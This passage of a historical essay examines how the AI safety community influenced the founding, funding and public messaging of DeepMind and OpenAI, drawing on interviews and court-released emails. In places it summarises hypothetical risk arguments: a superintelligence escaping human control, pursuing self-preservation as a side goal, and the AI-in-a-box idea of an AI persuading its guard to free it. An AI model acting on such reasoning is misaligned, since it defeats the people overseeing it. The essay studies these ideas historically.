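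This does not show that they would never have paid, because their own forecasts gave them a reason to wait. Moravec had written in 1998 that the best supercomputers were approaching the power of a brain. But he thought AI research would have to wait until such power became affordable, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when there were millions of real people to hire. An investor who accepted Kurzweil's curve in 2005 could have waited ten or fifteen years and still expected to be in time. The lack of investment before 2010 is therefore better evidence that AGI companies needed a further push to start when they did than that they needed one to start at all.

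In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) considers whether belief in the singularity was necessary for the technology. He compares it with the Calvinist fear of damnation, which the sociologist Max Weber thought had driven people to accumulate the capital that modern economies needed. Dreams of immortality and abundance may similarly have persuaded people to pay for AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative and expensive. Farrell adds, "Perhaps not." Even if the comparison holds, it covers the whole culture, including Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, so it doesn't show what would have happened if just the people worried about catastrophe had been missing. DeepMind is a better test, because its founders knew both groups and met Thiel, who became an early investor, at the Singularity Summit in 2010.

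## How DeepMind's founders came to their aim and their money

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in September 2010 to build AGI. Google bought the company in 2014. The safety community had little to do with Hassabis's interest in AGI but more with Legg's. Its largest contribution to DeepMind was a conference where they could meet an investor.

### Hassabis: chess, games and the brain

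Hassabis grew up in North London and was a chess prodigy by age five. As a teenager he turned down a seven-figure offer from a video-game studio to study at Cambridge. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby (2026), writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd.

Hassabis's account fits this. In an interview at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published with a transcript, he said he had wanted to work on AI since his teens. He had been reading science fiction, biographies of Alan Turing and Richard Feynman, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book about minds and formal systems. He was at Cambridge when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and Kasparov's brain impressed him more than the machine did, because Kasparov could compete with a supercomputer at chess and also speak five languages and drive a car.

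He designed games, ran start-ups and then did a doctorate in neuroscience, partly to find ideas for algorithms. In 2007 he showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also struggle to imagine new scenes.

Hassabis did these things in this order, and he was thinking about general machine intelligence by 1997, three years before the Singularity Institute existed. He also said at Stanford that if DeepMind had failed, he would have found a way to do the same work "in academia or wherever". He may make his career sound more planned than it was, since people tend to tidy a life story they have told many times, and he now has good reason to do so.

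Hassabis did agree on one point with the people he kept apart from. Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought a "singleton", a single project far ahead of all others, offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build it. Mallaby compares this plan to the Manhattan Project and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel Hassabis loved, so he may not have got the idea from anyone at the Institute.

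### Legg: a talk, a book and a warning

Legg dates his serious interest in superintelligence to a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky was then still urging people to build superintelligence as fast as possible. If the talk resembled what he was writing that year, Legg heard enthusiasm and little warning, which would make the talk weaker evidence of the safety community's influence on DeepMind than it first appears. Around that time Legg was also working at Webmind, Goertzel's general-AI company.

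His belief that AGI was fairly near had another source. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had formed it around 2001 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He accepted Kurzweil's claim that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades, and drew his own conclusions:

1. The more computing power and data there are, the more valuable an algorithm that can use all of it.
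2. Researchers therefore have a growing incentive to look for such algorithms, and will probably find some.
3. Better algorithms make computing power and data more valuable in turn, which attracts more investment in both.
4. During the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Big advances would follow and eventually lead to AGI.

The second step is meant to close the gap in Kurzweil's argument between having the hardware and having the software. An incentive to find an algorithm doesn't guarantee that one exists, but the step was a good forecast of what AI researchers would do. At the end of 2011, Legg thought 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI, and his mean estimate was 2028. In 2023 he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He held this view for years before anyone would pay him for it, so it can't have begun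 as a sales pitch.

The community's influence is easier to see in what Legg feared. His 2008 thesis at USI, the university in Lugano, is mostly about how ideal agents behave, but it also discusses the danger superintelligent machines could pose to human existence. In Despres's early, undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, Legg listed the safety of advanced AI and cognitive bias in financial markets as current interests.

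After Lugano, Legg moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he met Hassabis. On Halloween 2009 he lectured on "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at a meeting of a London transhumanist group. David Wood (2009) described the talk in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. On the last of his 43 slides, Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion operations per second. He also assumed that researchers would understand deep belief networks (a kind of many-layered neural network) well enough to have powerful algorithms that did the same job, and that neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.

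Legg concluded that many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and be allowed to use the supercomputers of the day, a thousand times faster than the desktop machines. An almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent, and by then nobody would have a practical theory of how to make it friendly.

The slide combines a Kurzweil-style extrapolation, some neuroscience and Yudkowsky's problem of Friendly AI. The forecast does not depend on Yudkowsky's point, and without that point the slide is close to a research plan for DeepMind, whose first successful program combined many-layered neural networks with learning from rewards. So it seems likely that Legg would have arrived at this plan without the safety community, though he might have worried less about where it led.

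### Thiel and the first two million dollars

The founders had trouble finding anyone to fund the plan. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that Britain had few venture capitalists in 2010, and that they were "quite confused" when he and his colleagues pitched a business plan to first "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else". According to the website Neuron Makers, the plan was close to unfundable by the usual logic of venture capital, because DeepMind would have nothing to sell for years and might never reach its goal.

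Legg's work on the theory of intelligence and Hassabis's neuroscience, however, suited the Singularity Summit, where both spoke in August 2010. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists Legg's talk on measures of intelligence and Hassabis's on "a new approach to AGI", which combined neuroscience with machine learning. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, also records that Hassabis met Thiel and secured his backing at the conference. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested $2.25 million. The podcast The Last Invention puts the sum at $2.5 million and describes AGI as embarrassing to Silicon Valley at the time.

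The money was only just enough. DeepMind began by trying to write a program that could learn to play old Atari video games, starting with the table-tennis game Pong. The program received only the screen's roughly 20,000 pixels and wasn't told where the ball was or how fast it was moving. It lost every game 21–0 for what felt to Hassabis like six months, though he says it may have been two. The founders were taking no salary, the money was running out, and he began to think they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, which could have been luck, and later it began to win whole games. With half as much money, DeepMind might well have closed before that first point, and it would have had much less to show a buyer.

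Hassabis and Legg could have approached Thiel without Yudkowsky's introduction, since both were on the programme of the Summit, which Thiel had helped to start. The Summit itself would have been harder to replace. The Singularity Institute organised it, and it brought people who wanted to build AGI together with a rich man who was willing to hear about it. Kurzweil, a co-founder of the Summit, might have run something similar without the Institute, but nobody knows whether he would have invited Legg, a little-known theorist from Lugano.

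Thiel had been interested in the singularity for some time. At the 2009 Summit he called it the most important economic, political and technological question people have to answer, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). The New Atlantis reported that he also described getting on board with the singularity as a natural way for an entrepreneur to "save the world". He shared the panel with Yudkowsky, and Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute moderated it. Thiel had by then been giving the Institute money for several years, so his interest in AGI owed something to the safety community too, although how much is unclear because he could also have got the idea from reading Kurzweil.

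DeepMind had other possible investors. A Forbes writer met two London hedge-fund managers who had flown in just for the 2009 Summit. They would have been convenient backers for a London start-up, but they were at the same conference, so they are poor evidence that DeepMind could have raised money without it. Neuron Makers names the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing as an investor alongside Founders Fund. He may have been willing to back the company without Thiel's firm, or its involvement may have reassured him.

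Even within Founders Fund, someone had to push for the investment. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, reports that Mallaby credits Thiel's partner Luke Nosek, who argued for it when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to make unpopular bets. This suggests that an investor didn't strictly need to believe in the singularity to fund DeepMind. Another investor who liked unpopular bets might have funded it too, but there can't have been many who would take a meeting about AGI.

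Hassabis could also have gone back to a university, as he said he would have, and kept working on AGI on a smaller scale. Legg told Patel that DeepMind could take on bigger projects with bigger teams than many academic groups. Professors also don't usually have to tell investors that their work will change the world.

### Why Thiel stopped, and who came next

Thiel stopped investing in late 2012. Mallaby reports that he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and AI too mainstream. Deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, had just become respectable. That autumn, such a network won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, by a wide margin. AGI was still disreputable, and in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg describes its believers in those early days as the "lunatic fringe". Thiel had probably noticed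 that other investors were becoming interested in deep learning, even if few of them cared about AGI.

Thiel's withdrawal suggests roughly how long DeepMind would have had to wait for funding without him. About two years after his first investment, a good deep learning team could expect to attract ordinary investors, so his money probably brought DeepMind's research forward by two or three years. It may have had more effect on how the company described itself. A team that first raised money in 2013 would have been tempted to promise better image search or speech recognition, and might not have mentioned an aim of solving intelligence.

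Legg told Patel that DeepMind had sped up AI, perhaps "a bit", but that much of what it did would have happened before long anyway, because other researchers are often working on the same ideas. He also pointed out that DeepMind had no part in ImageNet, which attracted a lot of investment. Legg has a motive to believe this, since he has worried about AGI for decades and helped to build it. Still, he is right about ImageNet, and he admitted that he found it very hard to judge what would have happened without DeepMind.

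The next investor with ties to the safety community was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In May 2011 he told Holden Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute had been the first group to alert him to the problem of making AI friendly, according to notes of the call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Tallinn has said that his fund was not in DeepMind's first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was correcting accounts that describe him and Thiel as the people who funded DeepMind. Without the Institute he would probably not have invested, but DeepMind could easily have found another buyer for that 1%.

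Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind mattered mainly because he talked about it. Mallaby writes that Musk boasted of it to Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company. Page was already interested in superhuman machines, but he may have learned about DeepMind from Musk.

By early 2014 Hassabis was tired of raising money, and it was doubtful whether DeepMind could keep paying for the computers it needed without Thiel. Musk and Facebook both tried to buy the company, but Google won, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The Times Magazine puts the price at £400 million. With three bidders, DeepMind would have found a rich owner even without Google, and it did not need safety advocates to arrange a sale.

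Google could also have done much of the research without DeepMind. Its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, began in 2011. That May, Tallinn called the researcher Moshe Looks "the lead AGI developer at Google", so at least one person there seems to have been working on AGI even before Brain had achieved much. But a company can build very good neural networks without saying publicly that AGI is coming. Mallaby describes tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who was more concerned with the near future. Google's founders took a longer view but were no longer very active in the company. Without DeepMind, Google would probably have had the technology at about the same time but talked about AGI several years later.

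### Science and safety in what DeepMind told the public

The founders explained DeepMind's purpose in two ways. Hassabis presented AGI to investors as a tool for science. He loved physics at school but thought there were too many big questions for one lifetime, so he decided to build something that could help with all of them. Legg also explained the purpose in terms of safety. When Patel reminded him of early blog posts in which the motive for starting DeepMind was to speed up work on safety, Legg did not dispute it.

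In 2011 Legg said he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, he said he didn't know, maybe 5%, maybe 50%. He thought the public was too little aware of the danger, but he also saw a risk in more attention. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he thought, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

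Inside DeepMind, the scientific case was more popular. Legg told Patel that it was very hard to hire anyone to work on safety. The first person they found, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but would only work on it part-time, because he feared that giving up his other research might hurt his career. So AGI safety was less respectable than AGI, even at a company devoted to AGI. Legg thinks DeepMind later gave the subject some credibility. If so, the company and the safety community each gained standing from the other.

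Safety was a formal condition of Google's purchase of DeepMind, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), which summarises an interview with Mallaby. Suleyman pressed harder than the other founders for a board to oversee ethics and safety. According to the same summary, Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward, because competition made it so hard for one company to slow down.

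Hassabis now talks about both the scientific promise of AGI and its dangers. At Stanford in 2026 he predicted AGI in about 2030, give or take a year, with ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Though he is outside the Singularity crowd, he called the present "the foothills of the singularity", and explained the phrase by referring to science-fiction writers. He spent longer on curing diseases than on catastrophe, but he also warned of a race to the bottom in which less careful companies get ahead, and asked for regulation that could adapt quickly. A host at the World Economic Forum still contrasted him with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, saying that Amodei was known for his focus on safety, while Hassabis had long described AI as a scientific project to understand intelligence.

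Legg has changed more. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he guessed that an AI able to do the mental tasks people typically can was about two years away. He discussed how to test for it, how an AI might reason about ethics, and what would happen to an economy in which people's work was worth much less. He still takes safety seriously but now talks about it as one of several problems society has to prepare for.

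Most of DeepMind's AGI narrative can therefore be explained without the safety community. Hassabis thought AGI was achievable because the human brain is already a general intelligence, and decisive because of what it could do for science. Legg thought it was near because of Kurzweil. The community may have added the fear of a race, although Vinge had written about that too, and Hassabis has his own version of it. He said at Stanford that if he had a magic wand, he would have had the best scientists build AGI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it arrived ten years later. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, helped start a rival in 2015.

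## Why OpenAI was founded

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company that promised to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole. Its founders included Musk, Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep-learning researcher who left Google to join. The founders later fell out, and Musk's lawsuit made many of their private emails public. The emails show that the founders feared human extinction and feared Google. Some of them also wanted control, and the scientists wanted to find out whether AGI was possible. Of these motives, the fear of extinction had the most to do with the safety community.

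### The plan Altman sent to Musk

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk a proposal, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces. It had three steps:

1. It is almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI.
2. If AI is coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".
3. Y Combinator could start a "Manhattan Project for AI". It would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers and pay them like start-up employees if the project worked. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit.

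Musk replied two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation".

Altman began by asking whether anyone could stop AI, a question that makes little sense unless AI is dangerous. He had blogged about the danger earlier that year. But a few lines later he proposed building it, much like the friend in Karnofsky's essay who hears that AI could be disastrous and tries to make sure the right people build it first. The case for building it is weaker than it looks, because even if nobody can stop AI, an extra competitor may make everyone hurry, and Altman gave no reason to think Google would handle AI badly.

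On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. A team of seven to ten people would try "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He suggested five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

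So Altman wanted the safety community's largest donor on the board before the organisation existed. He also consulted some of the community's researchers. The guests at a dinner in Menlo Park that summer included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei as well as Musk, Brockman and Sutskever. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said the dinner was explicitly about AI and that there were many others that year.

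In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Altman called the decision to start OpenAI "coin flippy" through 2015, because AGI seemed like a pipe dream and DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. He testified in 2026 that Google's lead almost stopped him from starting OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Founders like to say that their company almost didn't happen, but if Altman is right, losing any one of several motives could have prevented OpenAI's founding in 2015.

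### What the trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission, and a federal jury in Oakland heard the case in April and May 2026. Musk testified, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk said that Page had predicted a utopia and was not taking the risks seriously.

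The dates make this account hard to accept as it stands. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places the quarrel in 2013, while *The New York Times* places it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan by the time of the party, and if the quarrel happened in 2013, he waited two years to act on it. The two men may have argued about this more than once, and Musk told much the same story in a 2023 television interview, so he didn't invent it for the jury. Even so, the quarrel can explain only why Musk joined, because Altman made the proposal.

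Altman gave the jury another reason, testifying that the founders thought no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He and Musk were each trying to win the case, which may have shaped their accounts. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes Musk presenting himself as a leading advocate for AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had been happy with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it.

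The jury found unanimously within two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), so it did not have to choose between these stories. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* notes that this left the main question in the case unanswered. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict also did not settle why OpenAI was founded. The emails are better evidence than the testimony because most of them date from before the founders had anything to prove in court, though the two sides had some choice over which ones to publish.

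### Fear of extinction

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a superintelligent AI could escape human control and wipe people out. Altman and Musk both read it. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Early in 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded.

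The fear also affected the plans for OpenAI. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI (2024) published in its reply to Musk's lawsuit, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and urged him to support more work on controlling AI.

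The founders could have picked up this fear elsewhere. Musk explained it to the jury with *The Terminator*, and Vinge had warned of extinction in 1993. Musk had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in early 2014, so he was interested in AI before he read Bostrom. But *The Terminator* had been out for thirty years and hadn't led anyone to found an AGI company. Within a year and a half of recommending Bostrom's book, Musk had made his donation and co-founded OpenAI. The timing suggests that the book turned a vague worry into something Musk would spend money on.

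### Fear of Google

The emails contain more about DeepMind than about extinction. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to AI Directory, Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and once asked at dinner, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" PC Gamer also found Hassabis mentioned throughout the trial documents.

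In a September 2017 email titled "Honest Thoughts", Musk's colleagues Sutskever and Brockman told him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They agreed with him that Hassabis could create one. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) concludes that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI largely to reach AGI before Google and Hassabis.

Fearing a dictatorship by DeepMind, which in 2015 was best known for a program that played Atari games, makes sense only if AGI would give its owner enormous power. Bostrom had argued that it might, but Hassabis had his own plan for a single project far ahead of all others, and Musk may have heard about that plan as an investor in DeepMind.

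Facebook had as much reason as anyone to worry about Google's lead, but it did not share this idea. It set up its own AI laboratory and tried to buy DeepMind, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". Without the safety community, Google would still have had rivals in AI, but they might have seen no need for a non-profit to keep AGI out of the wrong hands. They might also have had less to fear in 2015, because DeepMind met its first investor at the Singularity Institute's conference.

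### Ambition

By 2017 the founders thought building AGI would cost billions of dollars and that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise the money. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive. Altman testified that when his co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children.

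In "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also didn't understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk replied within ten minutes that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. But Musk had written a week before this exchange that his control would "change quickly", and that he wanted a board of perhaps sixteen people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

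Anthony Aguirre, who now runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios after the trial that power, rather than love of humanity, was driving the whole business. That may be true of 2017, when OpenAI had impressive results and was worth fighting over, but it is less convincing for 2015. Altman recalled that pursuing AGI was then "cancelable", meaning that it could ruin a career (Fortune, 2025). He already ran Y Combinator, so he had safer ways to gain power.

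An ambitious person needs some reason to think AGI is worth controlling, even though ambition itself doesn't depend on the safety community. In 2015, the people offering such a reason were mostly safety advocates, readers of Kurzweil and a few AI researchers.

### Scientific interest

The researchers had their own reason to think that AGI was possible. In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email titled "The business of building AGI". He argued that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only needed faster computers. He wrote that past breakthroughs had come from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments, so faster hardware lets them find things they could not have found before. He thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware, and that in as little as four years, researchers with the right algorithm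 might run an experiment overnight with "an actual chance of waking up to AGI".

Seventeen months earlier, he had told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that large computer clusters mattered less than good people. He seems to have changed his mind because of what he saw in the lab, including OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2. Nothing in his argument comes from Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

Scientific interest explains less about why these people started a new organisation. Sutskever could have worked on neural networks at Google, which had far more computers. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, though Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. They needed some other reason to accept, and the mission gave them one. On launch day, as DeepMind prepared counter-offers, Altman told Musk that the recruits were joking that DeepMind didn't have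 "do the right thing" on its side. Brockman later called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". OpenAI might have been able to claim the moral high ground just by promising to share AI with everyone, without mentioning extinction.

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had got "many of us" interested in it, which presumably includes Altman (quoted in Smoking Robot, 2023). Torres uses the post as evidence that the safety community started the race. Alton's *Spectator* article *The end is nigh* quotes Altman's claim that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI as a sign of Yudkowsky's importance.

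Altman had reasons to say that Yudkowsky had done the most to bring about AGI, whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone, and two months earlier he had all but blamed Altman and his peers for it. Altman's claim was likely to annoy him, and it also made him share the blame. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for helping to bring AGI about.

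Although Altman's post was a taunt, he was right that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded. There is less evidence for his claim about OpenAI. Altman's proposals to Musk in May and June 2015 don't mention Yudkowsky, whose influence may have reached the founders mainly through Bostrom's book. The post is therefore good evidence that the safety community's ideas mattered to Altman, but weaker evidence that Yudkowsky himself did.

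### How the safety community received OpenAI

Some members objected. Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay called "Should AI Be Open?", and in January 2016 an acquaintance sent it to Musk and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger. Sutskever summarised the objection for his colleagues. If AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind first. Sutskever replied, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing its research was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

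Yudkowsky later said OpenAI's launch had wrecked an emerging spirit of cooperation among people working on AGI. Others in the community were more positive. Tegmark presented OpenAI's creation as good news in *Life 3.0*, and some thought OpenAI and DeepMind were better leaders for the field than a bank or an ordinary technology company would be.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted some influence over how OpenAI handled safety and governance. The grant was large for OpenAI at the time; Musk gave at least $38 million in all, according to Roytburg. In September 2017 Altman reported that Karnofsky was irked by the plan for a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI remained a non-profit. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 anyway, while Karnofsky was still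 on the board.

The grant came fifteen months after the launch, so it can't help explain the founding. OpenAI could probably have replaced the money, since Microsoft had offered it in September 2016 $60 million of computing for $10 million. But the grant makes it harder to describe OpenAI as a project that outsiders pursued against the community's wishes.

### Would Musk have competed anyway?

Some readers of the emails think Musk's stated reasons hardly matter. In their view, people like Musk want to do whatever is most important and believe they can do it better than anyone else, so he would have found another fault with Google even if Page had been polite. This would explain why he distrusted even Hassabis, whose values seem quite conventional, and why he showed little interest in improving other people's projects from the inside.

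Musk's later behaviour fits this, because he kept concluding that he should be in charge even as his objections changed from one company to the next. In early 2018 he told his colleagues that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" relative to Google, and he endorsed a proposal to attach it to Tesla, his car company. When they refused, he left. In 2023, by which time he distrusted OpenAI as well, he started xAI.

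This is a good argument that Page's insult was replaceable, but a weaker one that Bostrom was, because it assumes that Musk already thought AGI was the most important thing to work on, which few rich people did in 2015. Without the safety community, Musk might have put the same energy and money into rockets and cars until AI became impressive enough to attract him by itself. By then somebody would probably have pitched a rival to Google to him or another billionaire, perhaps by promising large profits instead of protection from a dictator.

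## What OpenAI's public statements took from writing on AI risk

The founders' emails stayed private until the lawsuit, so until then investors and officials could read only what Altman and OpenAI published. These public statements are also easier than the emails to compare with earlier writing on AI risk.

### How to tell that one text descends from another

An unusual argument that OpenAI shares with the AI safety community is better evidence that OpenAI took ideas from the community than a shared belief that AI is powerful and risky. Two groups can easily reach that belief independently, but they are unlikely to come up with the same unusual argument without contact. Citations, lists of people who read a draft, and changes the author made after one of those readers commented are also better evidence than a shared belief.

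Citations, acknowledgements and changes in wording are not conclusive evidence of influence. An author may cite a book that only confirmed what he already thought, thank a reader he ignored, or change a phrase and keep the idea. But all three are better evidence than shared vocabulary, as Altman's writing shows. In 2015 he repeated the main argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but wrote "superhuman machine intelligence". In 2025 he used the word "superintelligence" but left out most of the argument.

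### Altman before and after Bostrom's book

Altman's blog post *AI* (2014) predates Bostrom's book, so the book can't have started his interest in the subject. In the post he wrote that computers play chess with "no intuition or instinct" and merely search a huge number of possibilities very quickly. At a 2014 conference where the danger under discussion was unemployment, he said that computers and people are good at very different things, as Jones (2023) recalls in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*. He thought no computer was anywhere near good enough for cases that need judgement, creativity or empathy.

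Altman's *Machine intelligence* (2015), a two-part blog post, is much more alarming. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and argued as follows:

1. Programmers usually give a learning program something to optimise.
2. Most goals, if you think about them long enough, could make use of resources that people are using. Survival also helps with many goals, even if nobody asked the program to survive.
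3. Programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted, which Altman had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory.
4. So a superhuman machine could wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal, without any ill will. Altman compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands.

This is the central argument of Bostrom's book, which Altman called the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also mentioned "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments" without explaining them. They concern whether an AI locked inside a computer could talk its human guard into letting it out, and Yudkowsky had made them well known by playing the AI himself. Anyone who could mention them so casually had been reading the safety community's work or talking to its members. Altman had talked to some of them as well, since he thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser of MIRI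 and "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)".

Altman had planned to write only the second part of the post, on regulation, but when he showed drafts to a few people he realised that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. He didn't name the readers who needed the explanation, but they were probably his friends in business, since Karnofsky and Muehlhauser hardly needed persuading.

Altman's reasons for thinking such a machine possible came mostly from outside the writing on AI risk. He recalled his undergraduate adviser's excitement at brain research suggesting that all intelligence might come from a single algorithm. He was also impressed that neural networks could caption photographs and that programs had learned video games from the screen alone. To estimate when the machine might arrive, he suggested multiplying the brain's 100 trillion synapses by about five firings a second and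 asking when a computer could simulate that. The product is 500 trillion operations per second, five times Moravec's last estimate and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. Both men had used the same method, though Altman cited neither. He acknowledged taking the rule that the first such machine must do no harm to humanity from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov.

So the idea that AGI was dangerous came from the safety community, while the belief that it was achievable had other sources. Altman promoted both ideas at once. Soon afterwards he published a list of famous forecasting mistakes, such as a 1957 prediction that no one would ever land on the moon. The last entry was the claim that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to many otherwise smart people in 2015.

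### From the launch to the Charter

OpenAI's launch announcement that December was milder. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute published as *OpenAI announced*, the founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine the damage "if built or used incorrectly". Almost anyone who took human-level AI seriously could have written this, and it does not include the argument about indifferent goals. Future Timeline (2015) reported that many of OpenAI's employees and board members had openly voiced fears of existential risk, so individually they had expressed more alarm than OpenAI did in its announcement.

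The founders also wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that it should be shared as widely as was safe. Broad access was part of OpenAI's message from its first day. Little of this idea came from Bostrom, and Scott Alexander objected to it a week later.

OpenAI soon qualified the promise to share. It wrote on an early version of its mission page that it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". In its 2018 Charter, it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. Critics like Alexander had wanted such a change. But secrecy also benefits a company that will soon have something to sell, so the change is only moderate evidence that these critics influenced OpenAI.

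A better clue is the Charter's promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. Few organisations would make such a promise. It makes sense only to someone who fears a careless race more than losing one, and Bostrom and other safety researchers had been warning of such races for years. OpenAI credited feedback on the Charter from people inside and outside the organisation but named nobody.

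The Charter also says that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", so OpenAI had to build some of the most capable AI itself. Many advocates would reject that view. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman similarly made AGI sound both dangerous and desirable. He worried that an AGI would pursue goals its operator had specified badly, which is close to Bostrom's fear, but he also compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company", something people would want to own.

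### What the reviewers changed in 2023

Altman wrote OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) a few months after ChatGPT had made the company famous. He thanked ten people by name for reading drafts. Three were executives at Airbnb and Microsoft. The others included Christiano, Karnofsky and Nate Soares, who then headed MIRI. Soares later published his comments next to Altman's draft and the final wording, so anyone can check what changed after he commented:

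- Altman had written that AGI could help people discover new scientific knowledge. Soares called this an understatement. Altman added that the knowledge "changes the limits of possibility".
- Soares was uneasy about calling AGI an amplifier of human will, and preferred to amplify the best parts of humanity. In the final version it is "an amplifier of humanity".
- Altman had written that OpenAI would change its plans if releasing models became too dangerous. Soares found this vague, and Altman specified that he meant plans "around continuous deployment".
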